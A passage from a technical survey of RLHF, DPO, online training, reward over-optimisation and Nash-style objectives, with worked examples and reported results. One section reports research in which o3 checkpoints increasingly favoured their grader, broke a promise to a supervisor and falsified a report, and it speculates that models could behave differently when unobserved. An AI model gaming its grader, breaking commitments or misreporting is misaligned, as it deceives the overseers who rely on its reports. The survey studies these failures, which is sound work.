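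One of Swamy and colleagues' own measurements also supports an optimisation explanation. They scored the models on an objective that combines fit to the preference data with a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples. A round of online DPO raised an offline DPO model's score. If offline training had found the best policy under that objective, further training could not have raised the score. But the DPO loss does not include this KL penalty, so part of the improvement could come from a better objective. If the preference pairs were new to the models, better generalisation could also have contributed.

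### What the reward model adds

The fourth and fifth explanations concern the reward model. Developers often train reward models on more varied data than they use for policies, so perhaps reward models can make better use of variety. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which every response came from the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winners. With this dataset, offline DPO won 56.8% of the time. Online DPO won 58.8% when it started from the SFT model and 65.2% when it started from the offline model.

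They take the last figure as evidence against the fourth explanation, because an advantage remained without varied data. In the first comparison, however, online training from the SFT model led by 6.4 points, but by only 2.0 when the offline pairs came from that model. Much of the original lead may therefore have come from training on responses close to the policy, as Tang, Guo and colleagues found. The 8.4-point gain over the offline model includes the benefit of a second round of training, and this experiment had no second offline pass for comparison.

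The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that methods generally did better if they sampled from the current policy or actively lowered the probability of some responses, and that the benefits of the two were complementary. Swamy and colleagues describe the paper as arguing that online methods gain most when the learned reward is highest for responses outside the preference data. Offline training has few examples close to these responses, while an online policy can learn to produce them, but this helps only if the reward model is still accurate for them.

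Swamy and colleagues confirmed that reward models generalise better. They compared an ordinary reward model with two that used a policy's log-probabilities as rewards, one with DPO's reference term and one without it. All three used the same pretrained network and the same data. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on unseen pairs, and DPO's implied reward was the least accurate. The order was the same when they used the models to pick the best of many sampled responses.

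This attributes some of the advantage to the estimation gap, since one model learns more than another from the same labels. It does not explain why policies should learn less, which Swamy and colleagues try to explain with their sixth hypothesis.

### Is judging simpler to learn than generating?

Their explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. Suppose each response consists of three digits and the judge rewards those that add up to 20. A reward model only has to add. A policy choosing the first digit must also account for how many of the 100 possible endings give the right total, which is zero after a 0 or a 1 and eight after a 9. If the policy starts from uniform probabilities and the target gives each correct response 101 times the weight of an incorrect one, a first digit of 9 is nine times as likely as a first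 digit of 0 under the target.

A policy's next-token probabilities have to summarise the rewards of every possible continuation, so a simple reward can lead to a complicated policy. DPO has to learn that policy directly from the labels. RLHF first learns a simple reward and then uses reinforcement learning to derive the policy from it, so in effect it searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

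The equivalence theorem seems to rule out this advantage. Swamy and colleagues respond that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they can represent complicated ones. Their account attributes the online advantage to the estimation gap, but this gap depends on which of the many possible solutions training tends to find, and in that sense on the optimiser.

They provide three pieces of evidence:

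- A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was about as good as one with 6.9 billion at choosing among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries. A larger policy did improve the results, so judging summaries seems to need a smaller network than writing them.
- When they limited summaries to two words, which should make generation nearly as simple as judging, online DPO beat offline DPO by only 23.2% to 21.9%.
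- When they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a hidden human-written summary, judging became as hard as writing. Offline DPO then scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352, while a second offline pass reached 0.358.

The last two results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. When responses are only two words long, a dataset can cover a far larger share of the possible responses, and short responses may also be easier to optimise. A reward model without access to the hidden summary will predict ROUGE-L poorly, so online training on its labels should bring little benefit whichever explanation is correct.

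The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will disappear with unlimited preference data. When Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of their dataset, the advantage of online DPO stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They suggest that closing the gap on summarisation would take far more labels than they had. That may be right, but a pure estimation effect would normally shrink as data grew, and a constant gap is equally compatible with an optimisation effect.

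Lanchantin and colleagues' results raise another difficulty. Their offline and online DPO runs both learned from the same reward model's judgements, so both had access to the simpler judge, yet online DPO performed much better. A generation–verification gap could explain why a policy needs many examples to learn from those judgements, but it does not by itself explain why fresh responses work better than responses from the starting model.

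Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO theoretically and give a mathematical example in which a separate reward model clearly helps. The true reward in their example has a hidden sparsity (only a few of many possible features matter), and RLHF needs far fewer labels than DPO to learn a useful reward. In standard statistics, roughly, identifying 3 relevant features among 10,000 can take a number of examples proportional to 3 × log 10,000, or about 28, while fitting all the features takes a number proportional to 10,000. DPO has to express the same preferences through token probabilities, and a rule that is simple as a reward may not be simple in that form.

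In this example, too, the advantage lies in the estimation gap, but it comes from learning in two stages rather than from sampling fresh responses. A developer might therefore gain some of the same benefit by training a reward model once and using it to label a large fixed set of responses.

### When the models are too limited

Shi and colleagues also show how online training can help with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Their theory covers the three cases described earlier and a fourth, in which the reward model cannot represent the true reward and the policy cannot represent the target:

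| Reward model | Policy | Result with perfect optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| Too limited | Adequate | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Too limited | Too limited | The order varies, and online DPO can beat both |

In the last case, online DPO can do better even if the reward model and the policy have matching limits, as the earlier example with three responses and a one-parameter policy shows. Perfect offline DPO lowered the policy's average reward from 2 to 1.94, because almost all the pairs compared the first response with the third and left out the second, which was the best. A reward model with the same limitation would make the same error when trained on these pairs, so RLHF would also end at 1.94.

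If the pairs come from the policy itself and an accurate judge labels them, the training data include all three comparisons. Perfectly optimised online DPO then makes the second response more likely and raises the average reward to 2.03, compared with 2.04 for exact RLHF with the true rewards. In this example, the advantage of online training comes entirely from the objective gap, because the same loss has a different solution when the pairs change.

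This result depends on which judge labels the new pairs. If the limited reward model labelled them, the labels would contain the same mistake, and online DPO would also end at 1.94. Lanchantin and colleagues used a separately trained reward model and a mathematics checker, either of which could correct such mistakes. Swamy and colleagues' reward model was trained only on the original preference data, so this mechanism is less likely to explain their results.

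A similar pattern appears in imitation learning, where a student model learns to copy an expert. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* reports that offline training is enough to match the expert on reasoning tasks when the student can represent the expert's behaviour, but otherwise reaches a limit that more data will not remove.

### When online responses do not help

Online training doesn't always work better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports that pairs from the current policy were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for a Llama-3 model, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. The paper proposes that preference training has an early stage in which varied responses help most and a later stage in which high-quality ones do. A model in the early stage may rarely produce the kind of response it needs to learn from.

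Once the responses come from the current policy, choosing among them carefully seems to add little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs in online DPO with pairs that an algorithm selected as especially informative. Selection made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long but did not consistently raise the win rate. It did prevent some runs of one small model, Gemma-2B, from collapsing, so its main benefit may be stability. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

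## If optimisation is the limit, why does more of it make models worse?

Training often stops well short of its objective's solution, but optimising harder doesn't always help. In many experiments, longer or stronger training makes a model's responses worse while its learned reward keeps rising.

These findings are compatible because the optimiser works from an estimate of what people prefer. The estimate tends to be reasonably accurate for responses like those in the preference data, so early training improves the model. Further training favours responses that the estimate overrates. The model then gets worse because the estimation gap grows faster than the optimisation gap shrinks.

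### A perfect optimiser with one bad score

Reward over-optimisation can happen even when the optimiser makes no errors. Suppose the reference model answers the toy prompt with A 79% of the time, B 20% and a third response, C, 1%. The true rewards are 0 for A, 1.39 for B and −1.39 for C. The reward model scores A and B correctly, but it was trained on few responses like C and gives it 2.77. The table shows the exact solution of the RLHF objective as beta falls.

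| Beta | KL divergence | Share of B | Share of C | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference) | 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 33% | 3% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 46% | 9% | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 49% | 39% | 1.76 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 4.12 | 7% | 93% | 2.67 | −1.18 |

The optimisation gap is zero in every row. The true reward rises at first because B is common enough to gain most of the probability. Then C displaces B, because the exponential of its higher score in the target formula eventually outweighs its rarity. A single training run can follow much the same path, so a run aimed at beta = 0.25 might produce a good policy before it reaches a terrible one.

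### The first scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and 90% of the labels were available for training "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

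They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed two formulas:

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b · ln d)

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b · d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much each step away from the starting policy helps at first, and b measures how fast that benefit shrinks.

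Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b · ln d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b).

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain from reinforcement learning would peak at 1.79 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and would fall back to zero at a KL divergence of 148. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n would peak at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples.

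Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

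Random noise in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gain in true reward is a fixed fraction of the gain in learned reward:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the true reward and the reward model's errors have equal variances, half of every gain in measured reward is real. Optimisation then improves the true reward by less than it appears to, but never lowers it. The true reward can fall only if the errors behave differently, for instance by growing as responses become less like the training data. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true throughout its training data but false for much longer answers.

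Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that, at a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. They warn that this result could depend heavily on PPO's settings. Comparing learned rewards at equal divergence, as in the earlier comparison of BOND and REINFORCE, is a valid way to detect an optimisation gap, but closing that gap may not make the responses any better.

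### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR summarisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant with a hinge loss, using seven values of beta for each. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

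For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results do not show that the logarithmic form is the right one.

With a loose KL constraint, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The decline began before they had seen any preference pair twice, so memorising repeated examples cannot have caused it.

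Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage, because none of these losses directly limits the probability the policy assigns to responses missing from the data. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from the reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately. In RLHF, policy size made little difference to over-optimisation, but larger reward models resisted it better. The small model's result seems consistent with both findings, because in DPO the policy also acts as the reward model.

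IPO was the least prone to the problem and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Models trained with DPO often learn to write longer responses, but penalising length only changed the shape of the curve and did not remove the decline, so the models were also exploiting other features.

### How far a given set of labels can take a policy

If the reward estimate is what makes further optimisation harmful, more labels should allow more of it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much more. They conclude that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

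√(the smaller of log M and K)

In their model, each response has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, so its expected reward is μ. The trained policy can depend on the M comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can be at most K. Two short arguments give an upper limit on its gain.

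The first argument concerns the KL budget. For any quantity f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Let f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, the logarithm of the average of e^f is at most t²σ²/2. Therefore

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

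Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the limit as tight as possible, gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The other argument concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about the rest. Choosing an unlabelled response therefore gains nothing on average, and the policy can do no better than to pick the best labelled response that suits the prompt. Let Z be the amount by which that response beats μ, or zero if none does. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the suitable labelled responses, of which there are at most 2pM on average. The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

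t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the gain is also at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the gain can't exceed the smaller one. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of that smaller limit, even with noisy labels.

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. With p = 1, the exact ceilings are 3.9σ and 5.4σ, a ratio of 1.38. If only 1% of responses suit each prompt, the ceilings are 2.5σ and 4.5σ. The ratio rises to 1.8 because the smaller dataset then has very few useful responses.

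The policy also has to move further to benefit from the extra labels. With p = 1, the KL budget must grow from 7.6 to 14.5 before the larger dataset's limit applies, which for best-of-n means going from about 5,400 samples per prompt to 5.4 million. A policy with a KL budget of 5 has a ceiling of 3.2σ with either dataset, so 999,000 extra labels would not raise it. In this model, a policy is limited by how far it moves from its starting point until it has moved a long way, after which it is limited by its data.

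The theoretical ceiling levels off but never falls, because the best possible estimate gives every unlabelled response the average reward μ and so leaves no falsely high scores for the policy to optimise towards. Performance falls in practice because real reward models extrapolate to unfamiliar responses and can score them too highly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

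These fits show clearly that returns to data diminish very fast, but they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, while log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

The fitted lines also had a free starting value, so the experiment did not test the predicted 1.4-fold rise. Sampling stopped at 8,192 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, and the true peak for the largest datasets may lie beyond that. Instead of training policies, the study used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the exact RLHF solution. This removes optimisation error from the comparison but leaves open how closely PPO or DPO would follow the same law.

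### How a weak optimiser can hide a bad reward

A flawed reward model does little harm if the policy barely changes. On the three-response prompt at beta = 2, the exact solution has a true reward of 0.41 under the flawed reward model and 0.46 under one that scores C correctly, a difference that would be easy to miss in a noisy evaluation. At beta = 0.25, the true rewards are −1.18 and 1.37. If an optimiser stalled near the beta = 2 solutions, the two reward models would look equally good.

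The scaling laws imply the same thing. In reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a was almost identical for reward models of every size, and only b fell as they grew. At d = 1 the formula gives a gain of a, whatever b is. If a = 1, training against a small reward model with b = 0.4 or a larger one with b = 0.3 would give a gain of 1.0 at d = 1. By d = 10, the gain would have fallen to 0.8 with the small model and risen to 3.1 with the larger one.

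A developer who improves the optimiser may therefore see results get worse and blame the new optimiser, although the fault was already in the reward model. Low reward variance can also hide the reward model's errors, because it slows training. A lucky seed can hide them too. For example, only two of Huang and colleagues' four smallest PPO runs moved far enough to ruin their summaries.

The ranking of reward models can even reverse during training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that act as judges and give their verdicts as text. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, while "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. The researchers trained both kinds on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used them to train creative-writing policies with online DPO.

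The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, when the gold judge rated each policy at its peak. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, a win rate of about 67%. Policies trained with thinking judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

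In one case, a policy trained with a specially trained thinking judge rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge had 542 points. A developer who checked only the final models would have preferred the untrained judge, even though the trained judge's policy had been ahead earlier.

Training the judge for longer did not always help either. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. Larger policies also peaked sooner with a thinking judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy did best at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. This differs from the earlier PPO result, where two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though training steps and KL divergence are different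 measures.

Moving further from the reference sometimes helped. With an answer-only judge, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak from 357 to 1,122 points. Within that range, the penalty seems to have limited the policy more than the judge's errors did.

The answer-only judges may have had an unfair advantage, because the gold judge was also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from answer-only training 42 times, or about half the time. A policy can also get high ratings from the gold judge despite obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

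### When a model learns what the grader wants

In the examples so far, the policy exploits errors in the reward without needing to represent the reward process. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected that more capable models might one day manipulate their reward deliberately, and that the scaling laws they had found might then break down. Recent work suggests that some models now tend to act on beliefs about how they are graded, which is one of the requirements for deliberate manipulation.

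Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about the grader.

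The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. Other pairs of copies set the grader's preferences against those of the developer's leadership or against a fictional European law.

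Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against every rival. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

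They then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. When a late version of o3 had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had a similar result.

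Only two of the four main coding evaluations showed a clear increase, and the other two gave mixed results. Fine-tuning made the early version break fewer promises whichever set of documents was used, so the fine-tuning may also have had side effects. The run trained o3's general capabilities, so the same trend may not appear when a developer trains on human preferences.

If over-optimisation does appear, it will be harder to notice. Learned reward and true quality could rise together throughout training while the model's good behaviour depended increasingly on its prediction of what the grader would reward. The damage would be visible only when the grader was absent or mistaken.

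### Remedies and what they change

Developers can respond to over-optimisation by changing the optimiser, the objective or the estimate of people's preferences.

Early stopping changes only the optimiser. It deliberately leaves an optimisation gap, in the hope of halting near the peak in quality. The learned reward keeps rising past that peak, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop and has to check an independent measure of quality often, such as fresh human judgements. For DPO with a loose KL constraint, even a check at the end of the first pass through the data may come too late.

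The KL penalty is part of the objective, but in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's PPO runs it affected the gold reward, their measure of true quality, much as early stopping would. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, but didn't improve the gold reward it could reach at any given distance from there.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak, and they change the objective by using the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages (π/ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses, where π/ref is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. The KL penalty each time the policy gives a response is proportional to the logarithm of π/ref, so a response that has become 100 times as likely is penalised only about four times as much per use as one that has become three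 times as likely. With the chi-squared divergence, the penalty per use grows with the ratio itself, so the first response is penalised about 33 times as much as the second.

On the three-response prompt with beta = 0.25, the exact solution with the KL penalty alone gives C 93% of the time. Adding half the chi-squared divergence to the penalty cuts this to 8% and raises the true reward from −1.18 to 0.83. The stronger penalty also restrains good responses, so with a correct reward model it would keep the true reward below the 1.37 that the KL penalty allows. C would still become the most common response if beta were small enough.

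The change to DPO takes one line of code. Huang, Zhan and Xie prove that their version can compete with any policy whose responses the preference data cover well. The data need not meet the much harder condition of covering every policy that training might reach.

Ensembles change the estimate by using the average or lowest score from several reward models, on the assumption that the models will disagree about unfamiliar responses. If a second model scored C at 0 and agreed with the first about A and B, taking the lower score at beta = 0.25 would reduce C to 0.02% of answers and raise B to 98%. The ensemble would not help if both models made the same mistake about C, and models trained on the same labels often share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

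Taking the lowest score is one form of pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward wherever it is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes such penalties as reducing the incentive to exploit a reward model's errors. Pessimism brings the estimate closer to the ideal one in Aouad and colleagues' theory, where unlabelled responses never receive high scores. However, it may also lead the policy to avoid good but unfamiliar responses. The remedies also overlap, since Huang, Zhan and Xie describe their chi-squared penalty as an implicit form of pessimism that acts through the objective.

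The most direct way to improve the estimate is to collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated from their formula that the gain would increase by b · d · ln k if a developer covered the distance d in k equal rounds and trained a new reward model for each. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, four rounds would add 2.5 to the original peak of 1.8. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula must also fail once the rounds become very short.

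Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model without new labels. They give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and keep training its final layers on preference pairs made from the responses it scores highest and lowest. With RLOO, this raised the win rate on TL;DR by 6.3 points. If the reward model confidently prefers a bad response, however, the update may strengthen the mistake, because there are no new labels to correct it.

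Better estimates may help less with reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly anticipates its grader earns full reward, so training does not push it to change its strategy. If errors were removed from the reward, such a model would have fewer chances to misbehave during training, but it could still behave differently once it believed nobody was grading it.

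## When is the objective itself the limit?

Even with unlimited labels and an exact solution to the RLHF objective, a developer might get a poor model, because a single reward can't represent some patterns of preference and the response that wins most comparisons isn't always the most useful. Better optimisation can't fix these faults, so they are the best argument for working on objectives.

### Preferences that form a cycle

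Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward. It predicts 50% for every pair, and more labels would not change that. With equal rewards, the target distribution is the reference model for any beta.

Maximising the win rate against a fixed competitor can produce a policy that is easy to beat. For example, a reference model might answer A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. If C beats A 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, a model that always answers C would beat the reference model 78% of the time. But a model that always answers B would beat that new model 90% of the time.

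The result also depends on how often each pair appears. If the dataset has twice as many comparisons between A and B as between either of the other pairs, A's fitted reward is 0.66 higher than B's, with C's halfway between. With beta = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equally often, the exact solution is a policy that gives A 96% of the time, even though always giving C would beat that policy 88% of the time.

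Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulates random mixes of preferences in a small case and finds cycles in about 6% of them. It also proves that, under its assumptions about how labellers differ, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among poor responses does little harm if a majority prefers some other response to each of them.

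There is less evidence on how often real preferences between good responses form cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built its cyclic test data artificially, by judging each pair of UltraFeedback responses on a different criterion, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for the next. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by treating measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a knowledge test. Both results show that combining criteria easily creates cycles, but they don't show that a typical preference dataset contains many.

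AI judges can also add preference cycles. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a language model's repeated choices can form a cycle, possibly because the model switches between several orderings that are each consistent.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed an objective that does not need a reward for each response. They train a preference model that reads two responses together and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. They then look for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

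maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a game between two policies with the same options, so the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the 90% cycle, the solution gives each response a third of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the solution must be a mixture of responses whenever no single response beats all the others.

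Training each policy against its latest version may never settle. If raters prefer C to A, B to C, and A to B, the policy can keep cycling through the three answers. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the policy against an opponent partway between the current policy and the reference model. They prove that, with exact updates and a KL penalty of strength β, the policy's divergence from the solution after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps.

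They also argue that the Nash solution is more stable than RLHF's. In their example, three groups of people create a weak cycle. RLHF without a KL penalty always gives one response if one group is slightly smaller than the others, and a different response if that group is slightly larger. The Nash solution stays close to an even mixture in both cases.

The KL penalty removes most of that contrast. If the smaller group is one percentage point below a third of the population, the Bradley–Terry rewards for the best and worst responses differ by only about 0.02. With beta = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three responses equally often, RLHF's exact solution would give them 37%, 33% and 30% of the time, so it wouldn't jump either.

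### When near-certain preferences overpower the KL penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified a fault that arises even when preferences contain no cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, which grows without limit as the preference approaches certainty. Raising the preference from 50% to 80% adds 1.39 to the difference, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. At 100% the difference is infinite, so the policy that exactly optimises the objective never produces the losing response, however large the KL penalty coefficient beta is.

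Small datasets make this worse. If three people labelled the toy pair, in which 80% of people prefer B, there is about a 50% chance that all three would choose B. With those unanimous labels, the exact DPO solution always answers B, whereas with unlimited labels and beta = 1 it would answer B half the time. This error is part of the estimation gap, but the objective greatly magnifies it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model. The regularised model underfits the preference labels, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. This underfitting makes the final policy better. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

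Their remedy, IPO, uses the preference probability itself instead of its log odds. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the penalty always has some effect. For a toy pair with unanimous labels and β = 1, the exact IPO solution gives B a probability of only 29%, up from 20% in the reference model. But in the tuned comparisons by Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO and DPO performed about equally well. Early stopping and a well-chosen β may already prevent most of the damage.

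With unlimited labels, the deeper problem is that the reward measures how consistently people prefer one response over another, not how much the difference matters. If everyone prefers a response with one spelling mistake corrected, the reward difference is infinite. If 80% of people prefer an answer that would save them hours of work, the difference is only 1.39.

### When people disagree

Suppose 60% of people find response A more useful than response B by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40% find B more useful by 1. If everyone votes for the response they find more useful, A wins 60% to 40%. But B is more useful on average, by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. A reward model trained on these votes will score A higher, and A will also have the higher win rate.

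*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how large such losses can get. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average usefulness to the average usefulness of the method's policy. The comparison includes only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the possible average usefulness.

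They assume that people vote with some randomness, each following a separate Bradley–Terry model. A person chooses response x over y with probability σ(s × (usefulness of x − usefulness of y)), where s measures how consistently people choose.

This randomness helps, because people with weak preferences vote less consistently. At s = 4.6, a person chooses a useless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. In the 60/40 example, people who slightly prefer A choose it only 61% of the time at this value of s, and B gets 63% of all votes. A wins only if s is above about 16. At that value, someone who strongly prefers B would choose A about once in nine million comparisons.

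This fix depends on people choosing more consistently when they care more. If consistency instead depends on how easy a difference is to see, people may choose consistently between two greetings but inconsistently between two medical answers, and the majority could again outvote the people with more at stake.

Gölz and colleagues derive these bounds for unlimited data and exact optimisation. The simplified forms apply when s is large.

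| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about s, at most of order s² | can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about s/2 | at least about s/2 |

At s = 4.6, the exact bound for Nash learning is 2.34. For RLHF without a KL limit, the upper bound is the square of that, about 5.5.

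The proof for Nash learning is short. The curve σ has its steepest slope, L = 1/4, at zero, and its average slope between 0 and s is ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s. The curve lies below straight lines with these slopes, so averaging over everyone gives

win rate of π over π′ − 1/2 ≤ s × (L × U(π) − ℓ × U(π′))

where U is average usefulness. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the most useful one. The left side is therefore at least zero when π is the Nash policy and π′ is the most useful policy, so U(best)/U(Nash) is at most L/ℓ. At s = 4.6, ℓ is 0.107 and the ratio is 2.34.

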